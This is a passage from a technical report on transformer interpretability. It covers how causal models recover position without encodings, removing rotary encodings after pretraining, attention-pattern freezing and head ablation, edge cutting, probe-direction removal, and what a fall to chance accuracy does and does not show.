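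The full transformer scored 1.709 nats, and the same network without its positional encoding scored 1.364, a loss of 0.35 nats or about half a bit. An MLP that receives the whole history as one long vector scored 1.679. Each hour has its own slot in that vector, so the MLP's input already contains the order. Here, information about when each measurement was taken improved the score more than ten times as much as attention did.

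A causal language model can still work without its positional encoding, but this policy may have suffered because it appears to have only one block. Its 6,400 parameters leave no room for a second block of the stated size. The policy chooses the next infusion rate from the last position. As shown earlier, a single causal layer without an encoding receives everything before the latest token as an unordered collection, so a concentration that rose and then fell can look the same as one that fell and then rose. A second block could in principle distinguish them, so training a two-block version without an encoding would be a simple test of this explanation.

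The size of the loss is less certain than its direction. Each network in this comparison trained for only 200 iterations, compared with 1,000 for the main results, so the version without an encoding may also have been learning more slowly. The reported standard errors include variation between simulated experiments but not between training runs.

### How position returns

There are two main accounts of how a causal network gets position information without positional encodings. Chi and colleagues attribute it to the variance of attention outputs, which is proportional to $1/m$ at position $m$. Zuo and colleagues, in *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings*, attribute it to vectors at nearby positions being more similar than vectors at distant ones.

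A short calculation, original here, shows how closely the two are related. Suppose attention is uniform and the value vectors $u_1, u_2, \dots$ are independent, with mean zero and expected squared length $V$. Position $m$ receives the running average $a_m = \frac1m\sum_{j\le m}u_j$. For any later position $n$,

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|a_m\|^2=\frac{V}{m},\qquad \mathbb{E}\,[a_m^{\top}a_n]=\frac{V}{n},\qquad \cos(a_m,a_n)\approx\sqrt{\frac{m}{n}} .$$

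The first expression is Chi and colleagues' shrinking variance, which is based on the lengths of the running averages. The last is Zuo and colleagues' similarity, which is based on the angles between those averages. The similarity is about 0.99 for positions 99 and 100 but only 0.5 for positions 25 and 100.

An MLP can read a token's absolute position from the length of its vector, without looking at any other token. The angle between two vectors relates their positions, which suits an attention head. Suppose a head scores tokens by the dot product of their running averages. Before normalisation, the expected score is $V/n$ for every earlier token, so the head does not favour any of them. After normalisation, the score grows with the earlier token's position $m$, so the head attends more to recent tokens.

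Chi and colleagues confirmed that the variance still shrinks in a fully trained model, and Zuo and colleagues found the similarity pattern in both random and trained networks. These findings don't settle which of the two patterns matters. Both patterns also weaken late in a long text, because neighbouring running averages become almost identical in length and direction.

The vision results show that a network can store position without giving nearby patches similar vectors. When Mannes and colleagues switched off the rotations in the network with both rotary and additive encodings, their measure of similarity between neighbours in the last block fell from 0.43 to 0.09, while exact positions became easier to read. But that network still had its additive encoding, so the result is weak evidence about which signal a causal language model uses.

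Two interventions could help distinguish between the accounts. Rescaling every attention output to the same length would remove the variance signal but keep the angles. Applying a different random rotation to the output at each position would remove the angles but keep the variance signal. Because this would also scramble the content, the experiment would need a control that applies the same random rotation at every position. If a trained model without encodings lost information about token order only under the rescaling, that would favour the variance account.

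### Absolute position in trained decoders

Causal language models also pick up positional information that their encodings don't supply. Rotary encodings supply only relative distance, but models that use them still respond to absolute position. In *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026) traced this effect in Llama, Qwen and Mistral models. For each head, they predicted attention scores from the distance between tokens alone, then measured how much more of the variance absolute positions explained. They call this additional share "leakage".

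It is small on average, between 1.4% and 1.8% in the three main models, and concentrated at the beginning of a text. It averages 25–31% over the first five positions and stays below 2% after the first 25 tokens. This is what we would expect from signals that shrink like $1/m$.

Ruscio and colleagues then removed every rotation from the trained models without retraining them, which raised leakage to between 2.1 and 3.2 times its original level. Part of this increase may be arithmetic, since removing the effect of distance can reduce the total variance and so enlarge the share due to absolute position. But the result shows that a causal model still has position information when its rotary encodings are switched off, whereas the rotary vision networks had none.

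Removing the causal mask instead cut leakage to 9–35% of its original level. Ruscio and colleagues attribute this drop to the softmax, whose denominator under a causal mask sums over more tokens at later positions. They attribute the remaining leakage to positional information stored in the residual stream.

That division is hard to accept as it stands. They define leakage on the scores before the softmax, which the softmax denominator can't affect. In the first layer, the mask doesn't affect those scores either, yet removing it roughly halved first-layer leakage in Mistral. The regression may have used the weights after the softmax. If it did use the scores, something other than the denominator must have caused the fall.

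The residual-stream part plausibly comes from the first position. Under a causal mask, this position attends only to itself, so its vector in every layer depends only on the first token. Many heads give this token a large share of their attention, so it is called an "attention sink". In Llama and Mistral, the first token is always the same start marker, so it can act as a fixed reference point. With the mask removed from a Llama model, replacing the start marker's embedding with that of a random token reduced leakage over the first five positions by 40%, but overwriting the first position's vector in every layer with an average from the middle of the text raised leakage by 28%. Ruscio and colleagues attribute the rise to the variation between texts that this overwriting introduces. Both tests are confounded because, without the mask, the first position also attends to other positions.

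They also tried to find specific components responsible for the leakage in the smallest Llama model.

| Intervention | Leakage | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0111 | – |
| Remove the direction that best predicts position | 0.0107 | 3% |
| Zero the 52 heads that attend most to the sink | 0.0102 | 8% |
| Zero 52 random heads | 0.0092 | 17% |

The last row shows that zeroing a random tenth of the model's heads can reduce leakage by more than 8%, so the 8% reduction does not show that the sink-reading heads carry absolute position. Ruscio and colleagues conclude that the signal is spread widely through the network.

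These figures don't establish that random heads carry more of this signal, because they have no margins of error and another draw of 52 heads could give a different reduction. A head that attends almost entirely to a constant start marker also adds nearly the same vector at every position, so zeroing it removes little that varies between positions. The study measures attention, not performance, so it doesn't show how much any task depends on this signal.

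### Dropping the encoding after pretraining

If a causal model can infer token positions on its own, it may need positional encodings only while it is learning. Gelberg and colleagues tested this with a procedure they call DroPE ("dropping positional embeddings"). They train a model with rotary encodings, remove the encodings from every layer, and then briefly continue training on texts of the original length so the weights can adjust. They call this last stage recalibration.

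In the main DroPE comparison, three models each trained for 16,000 steps. One used rotary encodings throughout, one never used positional encodings, and the DroPE model used rotary encodings for the first 14,000 steps and none for the last 2,000, about two billion tokens. The DroPE model's final loss matched that of the model with rotary encodings throughout and was lower than that of the model without any. Since all three trained for the same number of steps, extra training can't explain the difference.

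Gelberg and colleagues explain the benefit by what happens at the start of training. They measure how much a head prefers particular positions, regardless of content, with

$$\mathbf{A}^c=\frac1T\sum_{i=1}^{T}\sum_{j\le i}c_{ij}\,\alpha_{ij},$$

where $T$ is the length of the text, $\alpha_{ij}$ are the attention weights, and the weights $c_{ij}$ describe the preferred pattern, such as attending to the previous token. Each row of $c$ sums to zero, so uniform attention scores zero.

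If all the tokens are identical and the model has no positional encoding, every head attends uniformly whatever its query and key matrices contain. Changing those matrices therefore has no effect, and their gradients are zero. With rotary encodings, the attention scores still vary with distance, so training can immediately start to build a previous-token head. Gelberg and colleagues prove that a weaker form of the problem persists without an encoding when the token vectors are close together but not identical. The positional preference and its gradients then stay small in every layer.

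They argue that this applies to ordinary models because initial embeddings are small. But in a pre-norm network, normalisation scales small vectors up to a standard size, which also enlarges the differences between them, so the vectors entering attention may not be close. Their measurements of real gradients at initialisation are better evidence. Without encodings, the gradients towards current-token and previous-token attention were much smaller, and the gap widened in deeper layers.

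Positional encodings seem to help for much of training, not just at the start. *Reversible Foundations* (2026), a report on a language model with 120 billion parameters, describes a further finding from the DroPE work that dropping the encodings at the very end of pretraining preserves the original perplexity, while dropping them earlier makes it worse. If encodings only helped the first positional heads to form, an early drop should do little harm, because the model would have more time to adapt.

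*Reversible Foundations* schedules recalibration just before the learning rate falls in the final phase of training, on the grounds that the weights can still change easily at that point. It cites the timing result in support, but that result compares late with early removal and doesn't test whether before or after the final phase is better. The recipe also normalises queries and keys once the encodings are removed, because the removal produces larger gradients that can make training unstable.

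DroPE therefore supports a limited claim, that a language model trained with rotary encodings can finish training without them and with no measurable loss in perplexity if it has time to adjust. The model that never had encodings also learned to predict text, but less well on the same budget, so the encodings helped learning but weren't strictly necessary. The recalibrated model may still use position, since it could have learned during those 2,000 steps to rely on the signals that the mask provides.

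The practical reason for dropping the encodings is to handle longer texts. The usual alternative slows the rotations so that distant tokens don't produce angles the model never saw in training. To double the length, for example, the simplest method halves every rotation speed, so two tokens 1,000 places apart get the angles that tokens 500 apart had in training. More refined methods such as YaRN leave the fast rotations nearly unchanged but still have to slow the slowest ones. Heads that match tokens by content rely mostly on those slow rotations, so their attention shifts, most of all for distant tokens.

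Gelberg and colleagues tested models on texts twice the training length. With YaRN and no further training, perplexity stayed steady, but the model couldn't retrieve a fact placed far from the question. It did about as well as a model whose input was cropped to the training length. After DroPE, models could retrieve such facts without any training on long texts. Perplexity alone would not have shown this difference, because predicting the next word depends mostly on nearby text.

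### Position in the attention scores or in the values

A network may need position in one part of attention and do better without it in another. In *Positional Attention*, Back de Luca, Giapitzakis and colleagues (2024) built a transformer whose queries and keys receive only positional encodings and whose values receive only the content. Each head's attention pattern is therefore the same for every input, though it is still learned in training. They compared this model with a standard transformer, which receives numbers and positions together, on tasks such as sorting eight numbers.

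The table gives the median squared error after adjusting for the size of the numbers.

| Task | Network | Numbers from the training range | Range ten times as wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running total | Positional | 0.000006 | 0.0013 |
| Running total | Standard | 0.000005 | 1.09 |
| Running minimum | Positional | 0.00001 | 0.0004 |
| Running minimum | Standard | 0.000002 | 0.14 |
| Sorting | Positional | 0.00012 | 0.0007 |
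| Sorting | Standard | 0.0009 | 0.52 |

The standard network's error is hundreds of times higher than the other network's on numbers above the training range. Both networks do well within that range, so a test confined to it would show little effect from where positional information is placed.

Back de Luca and colleagues compared seven arrangements of positional encodings, including one with none, on running totals and sorting. They conclude that good performance on larger numbers requires queries and keys that receive only positional encodings, and values that receive none. The network without encodings can't succeed even on familiar numbers, because these tasks used no causal mask. If it turns (1, 3) into the correct running totals (1, 4), then by symmetry it must turn (3, 1) into (4, 1), but the right answer is (3, 4).

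Position may do harm in the values because it stops the network's output from scaling with its input. This explanation is original to this report. If every input number is multiplied by ten, the attention weights in the positional network stay the same, because they don't depend on the numbers, and the values become ten times as large. An MLP with ReLU units and no bias terms also multiplies its output by ten, so the whole network does. Running totals, running minimums and sorted lists scale in the same way, so a network that has learned them on small numbers also gets larger ones right. Adding position vectors to the values breaks this scaling because the vectors don't grow with the numbers. Putting the numbers into the queries and keys breaks it too, because the scores then grow and attention becomes sharper.

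The same design does badly on tasks where attention has to depend on the input's content. On a chained retrieval task with up to three hops, the standard transformer reached almost zero loss with three layers, while the positional one generally did worse and needed many more layers to come close. Back de Luca and colleagues had proved that enough layers can make up for the fixed attention pattern, so they suspect the difficulty lies in training. Neither network could handle test sequences with letters that hadn't appeared in training.

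### A random encoding is still an encoding

Freezing an encoding at random values differs from removing it, because random vectors still distinguish the positions and the rest of the network can learn to use them. Many successful encodings are never trained. The experiment-planning policy used fixed sine and cosine waves, and Back de Luca and colleagues gave each position a fixed vector with a single 1 in that position's place.

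With sine and cosine encodings, moving one place back is the same rotation everywhere in the text, so a previous-token head needs only one small matrix. A random encoding lacks this regularity, so the head has to learn a separate association between each position and the one before it. The head will have difficulty doing this for long sequences because its query-key product has limited rank. A random encoding also doesn't help a network handle positions beyond the training length.

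Removing the positional encoding and freezing it at random values have different effects when a bidirectional network has to answer the earlier question of whether A came before B on paired test sequences. Removing the encoding forces accuracy to 50%, while a network with a frozen encoding can still learn the answer. The Gaussian task can't show this difference.

The distinction between removing positional information and shuffling it largely disappears in a trained network, which has already learned to use its positional encoding. In the rotary vision networks, Mannes and colleagues first switched off the early rotations, then altered the head that did most to rebuild positional information in the later blocks. Removing that head's rotations lowered accuracy by 4.3 to 7.6 points across three networks, and giving it rotations from shuffled positions lowered it by 3.5 to 6.2 points.

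## Freezing and knocking out attention in trained models

When a researcher ablates an attention head in a trained network, the damage depends on both what the head did and what the researcher replaces its output with.

### What goes in the head's place

To ablate an attention head in a trained model, a researcher runs the model on an input up to that head, overwrites one quantity, and runs the remaining layers on the altered residual stream, without changing any weights. The quantity can be the head's output, its attention pattern, or a single entry of that pattern.

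Suppose a head gives three tokens the weights 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04, and the values it reads from them are the single numbers 10, 2 and −1. Its output is then 9.08. The table shows the output under five interventions, using invented averages.

| Intervention | Weights | Output | What is unusual for later layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero the output | – | 0 | The head's usual contribution is missing, even the part that never varies |
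| Average output | – | 3 | Possibly a vector that no real input produces |
| Average pattern | 0.40, 0.30, 0.30 | 4.3 | A blend of tokens where the head normally picks one |
| Another input's pattern | 0.05, 0.90, 0.05 | 2.25 | Information from a position that mattered in a different text |
| Cut the edge to the first token | 0, 0.60, 0.40 | 0.8 | Tokens the head normally ignores, at ten times their usual weight |

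Zeroing a head's output removes more than the information it carries. For example, if a head focused on the start marker outputs a constant vector, zeroing it also removes that constant, which later layers may have adapted to. Replacing the output with its average over a dataset keeps the constant and removes only what varies. But if a head writes +1 after a singular subject and −1 after a plural one, its average is close to 0, which marks the subject as neither, a case the later layers were never trained on.

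Replacing a head's attention pattern with an average leaves more of the head working. The researcher records the pattern on many inputs, averages it entry by entry, and multiplies this fixed average by the current input's values.

To insert another input's pattern, the researcher runs the model on a second text of the same length, records the head's attention pattern, and applies it to the first text's values. The head actually produces these weights, but they may not suit the first text. For example, they might put high weight on the seventh token because it is a name in the second text, even though it is a comma in the first.

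Cutting an edge means setting one mask entry $M_{ij}$ to $-\infty$ before the softmax, so that token $i$ can't attend to token $j$. Token $i$'s other attention weights must still sum to one, so if the edge had weight $a$, each of them grows by a factor of $1/(1-a)$.

The choice of intervention depends on the question. Zeroing a head's output or replacing it with its average tests whether the network uses the head at all. Replacing the head's attention pattern with an averaged or borrowed one tests whether the network uses the head's response to the input. Cutting an attention edge tests whether the network uses one route between two tokens.

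### Fixing a head at its average pattern

Hassid and colleagues replaced input-dependent attention in trained encoders with averaged patterns and found that the encoders could work without much of it. Li and colleagues built on this in Selective Attention Freezing, which freezes only some heads of a causal language model.

Their main model has 124 million parameters and 144 heads in 12 layers, and trains on about 2.5 billion tokens of educational web text. Halfway through, they pause training, run the model on 32 texts of 4,096 tokens, and record every head's pattern. If $A^{(n)}$ is a head's pattern on text $n$ and $\bar A$ is its average over all $N$ texts, each of length $T$, the head's score is

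$$\frac{1}{(N-1)\,T^2}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big\|A^{(n)}-\bar A\big\|^2 .$$

They select the heads with the lowest scores, remove their query and key matrices, install the averages as fixed patterns, and resume training. Of all fixed patterns, the average has the smallest mean squared distance from the patterns the head produces, and the score estimates that distance.

A full table for one head would have nearly 17 million entries. Two lists of 4,096 numbers approximate it, one giving a preference for each position in the text and the other a preference for each distance between tokens. The approximation changes the final perplexity by less than 0.014%.

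A low score doesn't always mean that a head ignores the input. Imagine one head that spreads its attention evenly over 500 of 1,000 tokens, a different random half for each text, and another that puts all its attention on one of two tokens, each equally often. Both respond to the text. But for a single query, the expected squared deviations from the average add up to 0.001 for the first head and 0.5 for the second, because the first head's individual weights are so small. (The example is original here.)

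Li and colleagues also tried a score based on relative entropy, which compares weights by their ratios and would rate these two heads equally. Using it increased perplexity by 1.07% instead of 0.67%, so the bias towards diffuse heads seems to help. The heads selected by variance were mostly in the early layers. They gave 19% of their attention to the latest 64 tokens, compared with 41% for other heads in the same layers.

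Across three training runs, replacing 25% of the heads raised perplexity by 0.77%, from 23.86 to 24.05, and replacing 50% raised it by 2.49%. In a billion-parameter model, trained once at each setting, the increases were 0.51% and 2.03%.

Separate runs with three seeds compared fixing heads with deleting them, and low-variance heads with random ones. The random selection took the same number of heads from each layer. The table shows the rise in perplexity after equal numbers of training tokens.

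| Heads | Treatment | 25% of heads | 50% of heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low variance | Fixed at their average pattern | 0.66% | 2.50% |
| Low variance | Deleted | 0.81% | 3.03% |
| Random | Fixed at their average pattern | 1.28% | 3.63% |

Choosing heads at random nearly doubles the penalty at 25%. Fixing the low-variance heads to their averaged patterns does less harm than deleting them, but it reduces the penalty by less than a fifth at both rates. Most of what the retrained network loses through deletion therefore seems to be the heads' response to the input, even though these heads were chosen because their patterns vary little.

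Deletion also saves more computation. After equal training time, deleting the low-variance quarter of the heads worsened performance by 0.11%, with a standard error of 0.17 points, while fixing their patterns worsened it by 0.46%. Li and colleagues also tried a selection method designed for deletion, which multiplies each head's output by a factor and removes the heads whose factors affect the loss least. In runs where the intervention came later in training, this method did better than fixing patterns in models with 124 million parameters. At a billion parameters, fixing did slightly better, with a perplexity of 12.51 against 12.53.

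The increases in perplexity are small only when the model keeps training after the heads are replaced. Replacing a quarter of the heads at any point between 25% and 60% of the way through training raised final perplexity by 0.66–0.72%. Replacing them at 75% raised it by 0.94%, and replacing them at the very end raised it by 8.17%. At the midpoint, the replacement immediately raised perplexity by about 5.1%, and the remaining 2,500 updates reduced this to 0.67%. The 8.17% increase is therefore closer to how much the finished model relies on those heads' varying patterns than the 0.77% increase, which reflects what a model can learn to do without.

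Li and colleagues also replaced heads in the finished language model Qwen3-4B without any retraining. Replacing 10% of heads lowered average accuracy on five tasks by only 0.37 points, and higher rates lowered it further. In their fine-tuning tests on the smaller model, scores changed by less than 0.8 points on three tasks. However, one of these was a four-choice reading test on which the intact model scored only 26.6%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, so its score had little room to fall.

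Fixing the attention patterns of some heads improved results on a retrieval test. Li and colleagues trained several versions of the 124-million-parameter model to look up values among eight key-value pairs, then tested them on 64 pairs in texts of the same length. The version with fixed patterns scored 54.4%, while the ordinary model and two versions with deleted heads scored 26–29%. The unfixed heads could still adjust their attention to the input, so this doesn't show that fixed patterns alone are enough for retrieval. Fixing heads in a model that had already learned the task did not consistently help.

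### Cutting one attention edge

Removing a single connection is a more precise test than averaging a pattern, which disturbs every token a head reads. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (Sharma, Dawes and Raval, 2026) does this in small networks trained to predict the next token in balanced strings of brackets. To close a bracket correctly, the network has to know the type of the most recent bracket still open.

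Their networks have two layers with one head each. At a closing bracket, the second-layer head usually puts more than 98% of its attention on the matching opening bracket. They cut this edge in four networks trained on harder versions of the task, with up to 40 bracket types and nesting up to 18 deep. Accuracy on pairs at least ten positions apart, previously above 99.8%, fell by 96.7 points on average. Cutting a random edge instead lowered it by 1.4 points.

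The random edge is a weak control, though. It usually carries almost no attention, so removing it barely changes the pattern. Removing an edge with a weight of 0.98 makes every other weight 50 times as large, so the head loses the signal from the right bracket and also passes on a strong signal from the wrong ones. A better comparison would zero the weight after the softmax and leave the others unchanged, which would remove the right signal without amplifying the wrong ones. The collapse is still good evidence that these networks rely on the edge, since almost everything the second-layer head reads comes through it.

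### Removing what a probe can read

Sharma and colleagues contrast the cut edge with information that a probe can read from the network. A probe is a simple model trained to predict some property from a network's internal vectors. Theirs predicted how deeply a bracket was nested and how far apart two brackets were in the tree formed by the nesting. Predicted and true depth had a correlation of 0.67, and predicted and true distance had a correlation of 0.35.

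They then removed the directions these probes used by replacing an internal vector $h$ with $h-UU^{\top}h$, where the columns of $U$ are perpendicular unit vectors spanning those directions. Removing the depth probe's directions did not affect accuracy in the harder versions. For distance, they compared removing the probe's directions with removing random ones in a 64-dimensional network.

| Dimensions removed | Accuracy lost, probe's directions (points) | Accuracy lost, random directions (points) |
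|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0 | 19.7 |
| 8 | 1.5 | 48.5 |
| 32 | 45.8 | 75.1 |

They conclude that the network contains this information but doesn't depend on it for its predictions. However, the probes read the output of the last block. If the removal also happened there, attention had already finished, and the test couldn't show whether attention had used depth or distance. In their appendix, removing the probe's directions from the queries and keys reduced the share of attention on the matching bracket by 78 to 89 percentage points. That test removed 8 to 32 dimensions and would need its own comparison with random directions, but the result makes "unused" too strong a description.

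*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) raises the more general objection that deleting the coordinate a probe reads may not show whether the network needs the information. Suppose a vector contains the same information $y$ twice, as $(y,y)$, and the probe reads the first copy. Deleting that copy leaves $(0,y)$. The old probe fails, but a new one trained on the altered vectors reads the second copy perfectly. The network's accuracy collapses if it also used the first copy, even though $y$ is still there, and stays the same if it used the second, even though it needs $y$.

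In networks trained to report the nesting depth of brackets, Jiang found that deleting the direction a linear probe used to predict depth reduced the networks' accuracy by close to a third, but a refitted probe predicted depth as well as before. To remove the information more thoroughly, he repeatedly deleted the probe's direction and refitted the probe until no linear probe did better than chance or he had removed 100 of the 128 dimensions.

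Single and repeated deletion had very different effects on parity, where a network reports whether it has seen an odd or even number of ones. Deleting one direction removed at most 4.9% of the accuracy above chance. Repeated deletion removed 95% of it in the transformer, while deleting the same number of random directions removed 0.1%. This is much better evidence of dependence, although the procedure often hit its limit before the probe's accuracy fell to chance, and a linear probe can't detect information stored in a non-linear form. In one run of Mamba, a recurrent alternative to the transformer, the network still solved the task after 23 deletions had brought the probe close to chance.

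For the bracket networks, the same check would require training a new depth probe after the removal. If the new probe still worked, the unchanged accuracy would be weak evidence about whether the network uses depth. The edge cut doesn't have this problem, because it blocks a connection without requiring us to assume where the information is.

### Copying patterns from a later checkpoint

Cutting an attention edge tests whether a trained network depends on it, while supplying attention that a network hasn't learned yet tests whether that attention is enough for the task. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* runs the second test on Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints from throughout training. The experiments use models with 14 million to 410 million parameters and ten random seeds at each size.

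For a given prompt, such as a sequence of numbers that starts to repeat, the method finds the first checkpoint whose top prediction is correct. The previous checkpoint, usually 1,000 training steps earlier, still fails. The experiment has three steps.

1. Run the prompt through the later checkpoint and record one head's attention pattern.
2. Run the same prompt through the earlier checkpoint with that pattern in place of the head's own, keeping the earlier values and all other weights.
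3. Measure how much the probability of the correct answer rises.

After ranking the heads this way, the researchers copied the patterns of the top 16 together. This restored most of the missing performance on repeating a sequence, completing a repeated word, continuing a numbered list, and choosing the right name to end a sentence. Copying fewer patterns helped less. On the repeated sequence, the important heads included one that attends to the previous token and one that attends to the token to be copied, much like the two halves of an induction circuit.

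The earlier checkpoint must therefore already have had most of the other components the task needs. Coser and colleagues' copied attention matrices had little effect in a fresh network because the inputs didn't match, but here the two checkpoints are close together in training and the attention patterns are supplied directly.

An attention pattern that points to the token to be copied already contains much of the answer. The earlier checkpoint can copy the right token when given its position, but finding that position may be most of the task. This fits the paper's conclusion that learning where to attend is the bottleneck, but it also means that the restored ability comes partly from the later checkpoint. Inserting patterns from a different prompt, in which the correct token is in another position, would show how much of the gain depends on the pattern pointing to the right token.

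The experiment also used the same prompt to choose the heads and to measure their effect, which favours a positive result. On the repetition task in the largest model, the sets of 16 heads chosen with different prompts overlapped by 23% on average, compared with 5% for random sets. The prompts therefore partly share heads, but a set chosen on one prompt might have less effect on another. The ranking also left out heads whose attention to the first token increased for every query. Many of these heads had large effects, so learning when a head should do nothing may also be part of the ability.

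### Why attribution graphs hold patterns fixed

Researchers also freeze attention in trained models without removing anything. An attribution graph traces how a model reached its answer on one prompt. Its nodes are features, which are directions in the model's internal vectors that people can often interpret, and its edges measure how much one feature contributes to another. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) explains why earlier graphs froze every attention pattern at its value on the prompt.

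If the stream changes slightly, by $\delta x_j$ at each position, a head's output changes by approximately

$$\delta o_i = W_O\sum_j\big(A_{ij}\,W_V\,\delta x_j+\delta A_{ij}\,W_V\,x_j\big).$$

The first term is the change in what the head carries, and the second is the change in where it reads. Holding $A$ fixed removes the second term. The remaining term is linear, so the contributions of different features add up and the graph can divide the result among them. The model's answer on the original prompt stays the same because each attention pattern keeps the value it had on that prompt.

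Freezing the attention patterns means the graph can't explain them. For example, when Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku is given a text about visiting Aunt Sally that ends with another "Aunt", it predicts "Sally". The graph for this prompt has a strong edge from the first "Sally" to the answer, which shows that the model copied the name but not why it attended to that name.

In another example, Haiku has to say whether a banana is yellow, or whether it is red. For both colours, the graph shows inputs from features on the word "banana", which don't explain why the answers differ. Kamath and colleagues found that different heads carried the information in the two cases, with some attending to "banana" when the colour fits and others when it doesn't. When the researchers replaced yellow with red in the features that form these heads' queries, the attention switched and the answer changed from yes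 to no. Freezing all the attention patterns would have blocked this intervention's effect through those heads, because queries act only by changing the patterns.

To fill the gap, they split each attention score into pairs of features. If the stream at the query position is a sum of feature vectors $f_a$ and the stream at the key position is a sum of vectors $g_b$, then

$$(W_Qx_i)^{\top}(W_Kx_j)=\sum_{a,b} f_a^{\top}W_Q^{\top}W_K\,g_b ,$$

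up to scaling and error terms. Each term shows how much one pair of features raises or lowers the score. For "Sally", the important heads combined a general preference for names with a specific preference for names of aunts and uncles. This explains scores better than it explains patterns, because the softmax makes tokens compete. A token can receive most of the attention because its own score is high or because the others are low, and finding the features that hold the others down still takes manual inspection.

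### Backup components and other misleading nulls

Kamath and colleagues tested their explanation of the "Sally" example by removing the aunt-or-uncle feature from the keys of the relevant heads. Haiku then predicted generic aunt names instead. This required altering about 3–10% of all heads, but fewer than half as many when they froze the attention patterns of the other heads. They suspect that, without the freeze, later heads start attending to "Sally" when the altered heads stop.

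McGrath and colleagues named this kind of compensation the Hydra effect in 2023, after the monster that grew new heads to replace lost ones. Like the redundancy described earlier, it can make an important component look dispensable. Freezing the attention patterns of later heads at their original values stops those heads from changing which positions they attend to, but their value vectors and the MLPs can still change in response.

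A common way to test an explanation is to remove the supposedly important parts and check that performance falls. Kadem and Zheng note that this test assumes each part has the same effect whatever else is present. Measurements by Li and colleagues show how far off that assumption can be. Replacing the heads in the low-variance quarter one at a time raised perplexity by 0.058% on average. Thirty-six such effects would add up to about 2.1%, but replacing 36 heads together raised it by about 5.1%. (The sum is this report's own calculation, and the two measurements used different texts and slightly different sets of heads.) Backup heads could explain the gap, and so could small errors that grow through the layers.

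Networks trained on the same task can also do the same job in different layers. Sharma and colleagues trained four networks to match a verb to its subject, then cut the edge between the two words in the second layer. Accuracy fell to chance in three networks. In the fourth, the first layer also carried some of the information, and performance collapsed only when they cut the edge in both layers. Someone who had tested only the second layer of that network might have concluded that the edge didn't matter.

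A similar null result can come from repetition in the input. In *Single-Position Intervention Fails*, Cheng and Zhang (2026) gave the 28-layer language model Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct five worked examples of a simple task and a new case to solve. A probe could identify the task with 100% accuracy at the last token of the examples. But the model still solved every case after they overwrote its vector there with zeros or random numbers at layer 14. Adding noise at this position had no effect in any layer, while adding it at the first token of the new case disrupted 53–100% of answers in layers 0 to 14.

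They conclude that the model distributes information about the task over many positions. Much of the null result may have a simpler explanation. Damaging the last token leaves four complete examples, which may be enough for the model to do the task. Deleting the fifth example from the prompt and checking whether accuracy stays at 100% would test this.

Replacing many positions together did have an effect. Cheng and Zhang averaged the internal vectors from prompts for one task and inserted them at all the example positions of a prompt for another. At layer 8, with one well-matched pair of tasks (putting words in capitals and repeating them), the model switched to the inserted task in 96% of 50 tests. Across all 56 ordered pairs of tasks, replacing only the vectors at the answers in the examples switched the task 16.7% of the time on average, and the rate was below 10% for 40 pairs. On the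 well-matched pair, inserting the vectors in shuffled positions still worked 55% of the time, so part of the effect doesn't depend on which vector goes where.

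## What a fall to chance accuracy shows

If researchers ablate a network before training and it then scores at chance, the result shows only that the altered network did not learn the task with that architecture, size, data and training recipe. If they ablate it after training, a chance score shows only that the altered network did not perform the task. Researchers often draw stronger conclusions, but each requires an assumption that the score doesn't establish.

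### Three stronger claims

A fall to chance accuracy shows that the task requires the missing part only if no other network without that part would have succeeded. A proof can establish this, as the symmetry argument does for a network with no mask and no positional encoding. Without a proof, confidence in the claim depends on how thoroughly alternative networks have been searched.

To conclude that the intact network uses the part, we need a different assumption, that the trained network still depends on whatever helped it learn. This assumption can be false. Gelberg and colleagues' language models learned better with rotary encodings, but after a short adjustment they predicted text as well without them. Disabling the part in the trained network tests more directly whether the network uses it, provided that the intervention removes what it is meant to and little else.

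A still more specific claim is that the intact network uses the part in a particular way. Chaudhry and Gadkari make such a claim when they conclude from the collapse with frozen QK that the network must learn a similarity metric suited to the task. But besides comparing examples, learned query and key matrices can spread attention evenly, ignore some tokens, or make attention sharper. Freezing them at random values interferes with all of these uses, so accuracy could collapse whichever one the network needed. The conclusion follows only if accuracy would not have collapsed in a network that used the matrices in any other way.

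### One success and many failures

Saying that a task requires a part means that no network can do the task without it, so one network that succeeds without the part refutes the claim. Dong and colleagues' frozen-QK model scored 97% on retrieval, which shows that retrieval doesn't require learned query and key matrices, however many other networks fail without them.

A network's success without a part refutes the claim that the task needs that part only if the part was really missing and the score is well above chance. We can check the first condition by comparing the frozen parameters before and after training. The success also refutes only a claim of the same scope. If a network of width 1,024 succeeds without the part, a network of width 128 may still need it.

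Failed runs support the claim only gradually. Chaudhry and Gadkari's frozen-QK network failed with all three random seeds. If each run had a 63% chance of success, three failures in a row would still happen about 5% of the time, so at the usual 95% level three failures rule out only success rates above 63%. Ten failures would lower that limit to 26%, and about 60 would lower it to 5%. (The arithmetic is original here and treats the runs as independent.)

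Even 60 failed runs would be evidence about only one combination of settings. Repeating a run with new seeds doesn't test another learning rate, a longer schedule or a wider network, any of which might allow the model to learn the task. MixiT with 16 heads would still have scored poorly on addition with many more seeds, but the search over settings eventually found a version with 64 heads that solved the task.

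Averages can also hide differences between runs. Repeated deletion removed an average of 46% of the accuracy above chance in Jiang's four Mamba networks trained on parity, which suggests partial dependence, but the run mentioned earlier lost none. That network evidently didn't depend on parity being readable by a linear probe at that layer, though the other three may have.

### Four causes of the same score

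A network can score at chance for at least four reasons.

Accuracy can fall to chance because the input lacks the information needed to answer. In one of Chaudhry and Gadkari's versions, the network sees the example points without their labels. For any episode, reversing the direction $\mu$ and swapping the two class names gives an equally likely episode with the same points and the opposite answer. No rule can therefore do better than 50% on average, and the network scored 50.2%.

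**The network can't express the function.** The input determines the answer, but no setting of the trainable weights computes it. For example, a one-layer network that ignores input order can't compute whether A came before B.

A fall to chance accuracy can mean that suitable weights exist but training didn't find them before it ended. This probably explains the result when Chaudhry and Gadkari gave points and labels as separate tokens, since they had frozen nothing.

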